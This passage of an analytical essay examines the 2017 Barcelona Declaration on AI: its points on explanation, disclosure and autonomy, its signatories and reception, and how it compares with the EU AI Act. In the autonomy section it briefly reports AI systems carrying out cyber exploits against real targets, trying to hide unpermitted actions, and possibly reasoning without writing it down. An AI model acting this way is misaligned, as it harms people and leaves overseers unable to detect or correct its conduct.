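Researchers have also tried to interpret networks by examining their internal states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal state in words, and a second to reconstruct that state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the original state. A full account of how a network works is a more distant goal, and two leading groups have moved away from it. Smith and colleagues (2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and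 Lindsey (2026) announced it at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

The Declaration's claim that learned systems cannot explain their decisions is out of date if an explanation only has to be intelligible, but it is still reasonable if an explanation must reliably give the actual basis of the decision. The Declaration also says that making sense of a network's parameters will probably require a combination of knowledge-based and data-driven AI, but SHAP and the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made progress without any rules taken from human experts.

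### Identity

The sixth point responds to chatbots that pose as people, hide whoever is behind them, and manipulate political opinion, spread false claims or extort money. The Declaration proposes that it should always be clear whether a person is dealing with a human or an AI system, and that those responsible for the system should be traceable and identifiable. It suggests "water marking", which Europe could make compulsory, as a possible way to do this.

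An honest company can disclose that its caller is a machine, but a propagandist will not, so the authorities also need a way to trace the person who runs the bot. A watermark, a signal in the output that software can detect, might show that a text came from a particular system. It would not identify the user unless the provider kept records, and it would not help against someone running a system without a watermark. The Declaration does not discuss any of this, and the organisers did not develop the watermarking idea in their later commentary.

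The organisers' main example from 2018 concerns disclosure. That May, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to book tables and appointments. It put "uh"s into its speech, and the people who answered had no way of knowing they were talking to a machine. After a backlash, Google promised that the system would identify itself. The organisers concluded that the law should require every AI system to make clear at the outset that it is artificial. Duplex was a strong case for disclosure because people objected even though nobody suspected Google of propaganda or fraud. It did not test the tracing proposal, because everyone knew Google had built it.

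The organisers added that deception is pointless because people "sooner or later" detect it. This is hard to reconcile with the Declaration, which calls for rules because unsuspecting users cannot tell the difference. The European Parliament had already called for disclosure in the annex to its resolution, where it told designers to make sure that robots "are identifiable as robots when interacting with humans". The Declaration extended the idea to software without a body, where most of the deception was happening.

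### Autonomy and human knowledge

The seventh point concerns systems that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars. It calls for "clear rules" that developers can build into these systems, and for clarity about who is responsible when the systems fail, "as is indeed the case with all products".

Parliament was less confident on both points. Its resolution held that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics had to apply to designers and operators, because nobody could convert the laws into machine code. Parliament also doubted that ordinary product liability would be enough for robots that learn from experience and behave unpredictably. It asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, compensation funds and legal status as "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. The Declaration contains no such proposals.

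In 2018 the organisers cited the German transport ministry's guidelines for autonomous cars as a model. By their summary, the guidelines put human life before property, forbid discrimination in deciding whom to save, and require that it always be clear whether the human or the machine is in charge. Most of these rules specify what a car must achieve but not how developers should achieve it.

The same point addresses the fear that AI might one day overtake humans. The Declaration assigns part of this fear to "the domain of science fiction". The organisers knew that prominent people disagreed, and in 2018 they named Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as believing that the main risk of AI was that it would get out of hand. Parliament had taken a middle position: it recognised that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and it called for research into long-term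 risks.

The dismissal looks much weaker in 2026, although machines have not taken over. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also warns that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch. In 2018 the organisers described attributing intentions such as deception to a program as an "old AI disease". Whether a model really intends anything is still debatable, but investigators at a leading AI company now have to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

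In its eighth point, the Barcelona Declaration calls it "a very serious mistake" for companies to dismiss employees and replace them with AI, and asks that people continue to teach, develop and practise their skills. One reason it gives is that AI systems depend on human intelligence, either through experts' rules or through data about what people do. The other is that human expertise "still far outstrips artificial intelligence" in almost any area, particularly in cases unlike those in the training data.

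The second reason no longer holds as a general claim in 2026, least of all in mathematics and programming. Even in 2018, it did not explain the organisers' best example. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, a leading pathologist made errors in 3.4% of cases and a deep learning system in 7.5%, but together they were wrong in only 0.52%. The pathologist was more accurate than the machine, but the large gain came from their tendency to make different mistakes. A person can therefore improve the results even when the machine is more accurate, as long as their errors differ enough.

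The $92,000 loan suggests another reason to keep human expertise. Pratama and Tseng thought the false explanation would pass a casual review because it was fluent and got the level of risk right. An experienced loan officer would probably have asked why it left out that the applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income.

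## The signatories, publication and later use

### Who signed

No known article, report or interview names anyone who signed the Declaration. In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, Steels and López de Mántaras write that most of the participants signed after the presentation on 8 March, and that the text then opened for signature and discussion on the web. IIIA-CSIC's website held the list of names, but no published copy has been found. The two organisers are on record only as promoters of the text, though they very probably signed it.

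B·Debate's synopsis lends some support to the organisers' account because it describes the manifesto as open to "new" signatures, which implies that it already had some. Biocat's announcement does not mention signing. The publisher's press release, *Guiding the smart growth of artificial intelligence*, repeats the organisers' sentence almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence.

It is also unclear how many people "most of the participants" means. If the organisers meant the fifteen people on the programme, including themselves, at least eight signed. They may instead have meant everyone at the workshop, or the audience of the public day, but there are no attendance figures for either. Some of the workshop's speakers may not have stayed until the end of the second day.

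The programme gives an idea of who could have signed at the meeting. Eight of the fifteen people listed worked in or near Barcelona, three in Italy, and one each in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and the United States. Eleven worked at universities or research institutes, three at least partly for companies, and one for the city. None worked in France, the Nordic countries or eastern Europe, which made the group a narrow base for a text about Europe as a whole, though people elsewhere may have signed online later.

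The number of people who signed online is unknown. The page was still open for signatures in late 2018, and the organisers directed readers to it without giving a total. The total was probably modest, since they published the paper partly to make the Declaration better known and a large number would have been an obvious thing to mention. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, displays a running count for the Asilomar principles, which has reached 5,720.

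### What a signature meant

According to Biocat, the Declaration was meant to have anyone who designs, uses or implements AI commit to its principles, but the text contains no such pledge. It closes with the belief that AI can be a force for good, but that the danger of "inappropriate, premature or malicious use" is great enough to call for awareness and collective action. Signing it meant endorsing opinions and demands, most of them addressed to other people.

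The Declaration set up no committee, no reporting duty and no procedure for removing a name from the list of signatories. If a developer had signed and then sold a bank a credit-scoring system that could not explain its decisions, the sale would have gone against the fifth point, but nobody was responsible for detecting it. The organisers wrote in 2018 that responsibility always lies with the people who design and use AI, and that these people "should be held accountable", but they did not say who should hold them accountable.

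This was normal for such texts. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a catalogue of 167 documents compiled by a Berlin non-profit, labels each one a recommendation, a voluntary commitment or a binding agreement. Only eight are labelled binding agreements. One of them is the set of AI principles that Telefónica, the employer of one of the Barcelona speakers, adopted in 2018. A company can discipline employees who ignore its rules, but a group of researchers from a dozen institutions has no such power over its members.

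### Publication and press coverage

The Declaration went online on an unknown date after the meeting. La Vanguardia is the only newspaper known to have covered the result. Its headline, that Barcelona was defining the foundations of artificial intelligence in Europe, was generous for a two-day meeting. The Bioethics and Law Observatory at the University of Barcelona shared the headline with its readers.

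*The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* was formally published more than a year and a half later, on pages 485 to 494 of the last 2018 issue of AI Communications. Steels and López de Mántaras wanted to put the text on the historical record, bring it to more researchers and developers, and give policymakers and industry leaders something to use. Much of the article discusses how each of the eight points had fared since the meeting. Both men had a long connection with the journal, so the article's publication there is weak evidence of interest from outside their circle.

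The December 2018 press release gave the Declaration more importance than the article did. It quoted the organisers as saying the Declaration had "set forth a governance framework", and credited the discussion around the text with helping to shape the growth of European AI. In the article, the organisers had called the Declaration a code of conduct that had raised awareness.

A discussion paper from the same publisher used the Declaration as a starting point for ideas on encouraging good uses of AI and guarding against bad ones. Its examples of premature use included self-driving cars that went through red lights and recruitment software that perpetuated racial and gender bias. It also directed readers to the IIIA-CSIC page to sign the Declaration.

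### The organisers' claims of influence

Almost everything known about the Declaration's reception comes from the two men who promoted it. In their 2018 paper, they report that it came up at a hearing in Brussels held by the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, and that people discussed it at AI schools, including the 2017 Interdisciplinary College, a spring school in Günne, Germany. Both claims are plausible, but there is no known confirmation from the Commission or the college, and these discussions may have had no consequences.

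A larger claim is that the Declaration gave "additional impetus" to initiatives by governments and lawmakers in many European countries, such as the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and the United Kingdom. The organisers cite one publication for each country, and the four make a poor match for the description:

| Country | Publication cited | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A message to parliament on a responsible digital society | The Rathenau Institute, a research body that advises parliament |
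| Belgium | A report on AI and a fourth industrial revolution | The Royal Flemish Academy, with Steels as editor |
| Denmark | A report on the potential of AI and the barriers to it | Microsoft |
| United Kingdom | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* | A select committee of the House of Lords |

Only the British report was written by lawmakers. The Belgian report shows that Steels brought his ideas into a national debate, which is a form of influence, but not that anyone else adopted them. A list of publications on related subjects cannot show that the Declaration helped prompt any of them.

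The organisers are more specific about parliaments, writing that "in some cases" hearings referred explicitly to the Declaration's recommendations. They cite one, a Belgian Senate session on 24 May 2018 that opened an inquiry into the digital society. This is the easiest of their claims to check, because an official record of the session exists. They do not say who brought up the Declaration. An unprompted mention by a senator would be good evidence that the text had reached politicians, and much stronger evidence than a mention by an invited expert from the organisers' own circle.

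They also suggest that the call for investment had been "heard" (their quotation marks). France had announced a plan worth 1.5 billion euros, Germany was preparing one, and in April 2018 most member states had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. But the same paper opens by describing a more likely cause of this spending, a "gold rush" in which consultancies compete to forecast the economic impact of AI and governments draw up plans so as not to fall behind.

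AI4EU, a European project due to start in January 2019 with money from the 20-million-euro funding call, is the closest match to the Declaration's proposals. It was meant to build a platform for Europeans to share algorithms, data sets, ontologies and grammar models, much like the open resources in the Declaration's second point. The organisers write only that the call was "in line with" their proposal. The publisher's press release uses the phrase "as called for in the Declaration", which makes it sound as if the Commission was responding to them.

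### López de Mántaras's later references

After 2018, most of the known references to the Declaration come from López de Mántaras himself. With two colleagues, he wrote the editorial for a special issue on AI of *IDEES*, a magazine published by a Catalan government think tank. They describe the Declaration as the main outcome of the 2017 debate and place it beside Asilomar, the IEEE initiative and the Partnership on AI. The editorial's opening and closing passages are largely the same as those of the 2018 paper.

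The editorial differs from the Declaration on autonomous weapons and regulation. The editors agree "completely" with contributors who want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject that the Declaration's eight points leave out. They are more hesitant about regulation, and write that society should calmly debate "the need or not to regulate" AI, whereas the Declaration had already called for an authority to approve AI applications. The editors may only have been polite to a general readership, since the special issue invites debate.

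In his interview with Barcelona City Council during the Covid-19 pandemic, López de Mántaras reduced the Declaration's principles to three: caution, accountability, and not replacing people for profit alone. As an example of caution, he said that nobody should release an application before finding out what biases it has. The word "bias" does not occur in the Declaration, though bias had become central to the ethics of AI by the time of the interview. He also made an exception to the eighth point, saying that replacing the driver altogether would make sense once fully self-driving cars were common, because they would save thousands of lives.

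There are few signs of use by people unconnected with the meeting. *Bibliografia i webgrafia*, a reading list in Catalan for an online course, includes the 2018 paper among works on explainable AI and on how to define the field.

### The Declaration in surveys of AI guidelines

By 2019 there were enough ethical guidelines for AI that several groups had begun to collect them. The Declaration is missing from the three collections best suited to testing its visibility.

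AlgorithmWatch's omission of the Declaration is notable because its catalogue is broad. The catalogue includes an oath with no organisation behind it, principles from Užupis, a Vilnius neighbourhood and self-declared republic, the Asilomar principles, and the European Parliament's resolution on robotics. AlgorithmWatch also invites readers to submit missing entries. Probably nobody submitted the Declaration, though AlgorithmWatch may have received it and not added it.

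A widely cited review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) identified 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI. The only Spanish one is Telefónica's. The closest counterpart to the Declaration on the list is the Dutch Artificial Intelligence Manifesto, issued by a special interest group of AI researchers. Its inclusion shows that a text by academics from a smaller European country could be included in the review.

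Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents reviewed: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The Declaration covers transparency, harm and responsibility, but not privacy. It would probably have counted under justice as well, because Jobin and colleagues included the right to challenge a decision in that category, although the Declaration does not discuss discrimination. The review also gives the organisers some belated support, since the United States and Britain produced 34 of the documents, against 19 from the institutions and the other member states of the European Union.

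The third survey is part of the report on the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian text of 2018. Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018), in *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA*, compared seven documents in detail and listed 21 others that they had examined or consulted. They left out reports that were mainly economic or that dealt with a single field, but the Barcelona text is neither. Its length would not have ruled it out either, since they included the Asilomar principles while remarking that these were not a report.

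The Declaration would have been useful to Gibert and colleagues, because the seven documents they compared agreed on so much that contrasts were hard to find. The clearest disagreement was over who should control AI. They found that Asilomar mainly took the perspective of companies, with safety tools and self-regulation, while the French and British reports looked to public institutions. The Declaration would have added a rare case of AI researchers asking for a public authority with the power to approve their products.

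The Declaration's absence from three lists does not prove that it had no effect. An official in Brussels could have read it even if the compilers never came across it. But the compilers were looking for exactly this kind of document, and they found dozens of others from the same two years.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Some of what the Declaration asked for has since become European law. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The Act therefore covers, at least in part, three of the four examples in the Declaration's fifth point. The fourth, taxation, mostly falls outside the high-risk list.

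The Act comes closest to the Declaration on disclosure. Companies that supply chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A telephone call like the Duplex demonstration would clearly fall under this rule. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark the output so software can recognise it, and the Act's preamble, like the Declaration, mentions watermarks as one method. The Act falls short of the Declaration on tracing, because people who talk to an anonymous political bot have no general right under it to find out who runs the bot.

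The two differ more on validation. A high-risk system must pass an assessment before it goes on the market, as the Declaration recommended, but for most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the supplier carries out the assessment itself. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and many products that already required outside checks, such as medical devices. The European Commission can evaluate the large general-purpose models and restrict their sale, but the models do not need its approval before they go on sale. There is still no central agency of the kind described in the fourth point.

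The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. A rejected loan applicant could ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is weaker than the fifth point, which made explanation a condition of deployment. Under the Act, a bank may use a neural network whose workings nobody understands if it can interpret the output well enough to use it properly. The Act lets the applicant complain to a supervisory authority, but the right to contest the decision itself comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU had adopted a year before the Barcelona meeting.

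Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so in practice it is probably delayed too. The duty to disclose a chatbot kept its original date of August 2026. Of the three demands, only disclosure has taken effect through the Act, more than nine years after the meeting. Even after the new dates, the high-risk rules will not apply to many systems already on the market until their makers change them significantly.

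None of these similarities shows that the Declaration influenced the Act. The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 had already made similar demands on disclosure and explanation, and the Commission's officials must have known of it. The Act's preamble also distinguishes machine learning from "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", much as the Declaration divides AI, but that distinction was standard in the field long before 2017. Evidence of influence would have to come from the drafting papers, for instance a Commission document that cites the Declaration, and no such document is known.
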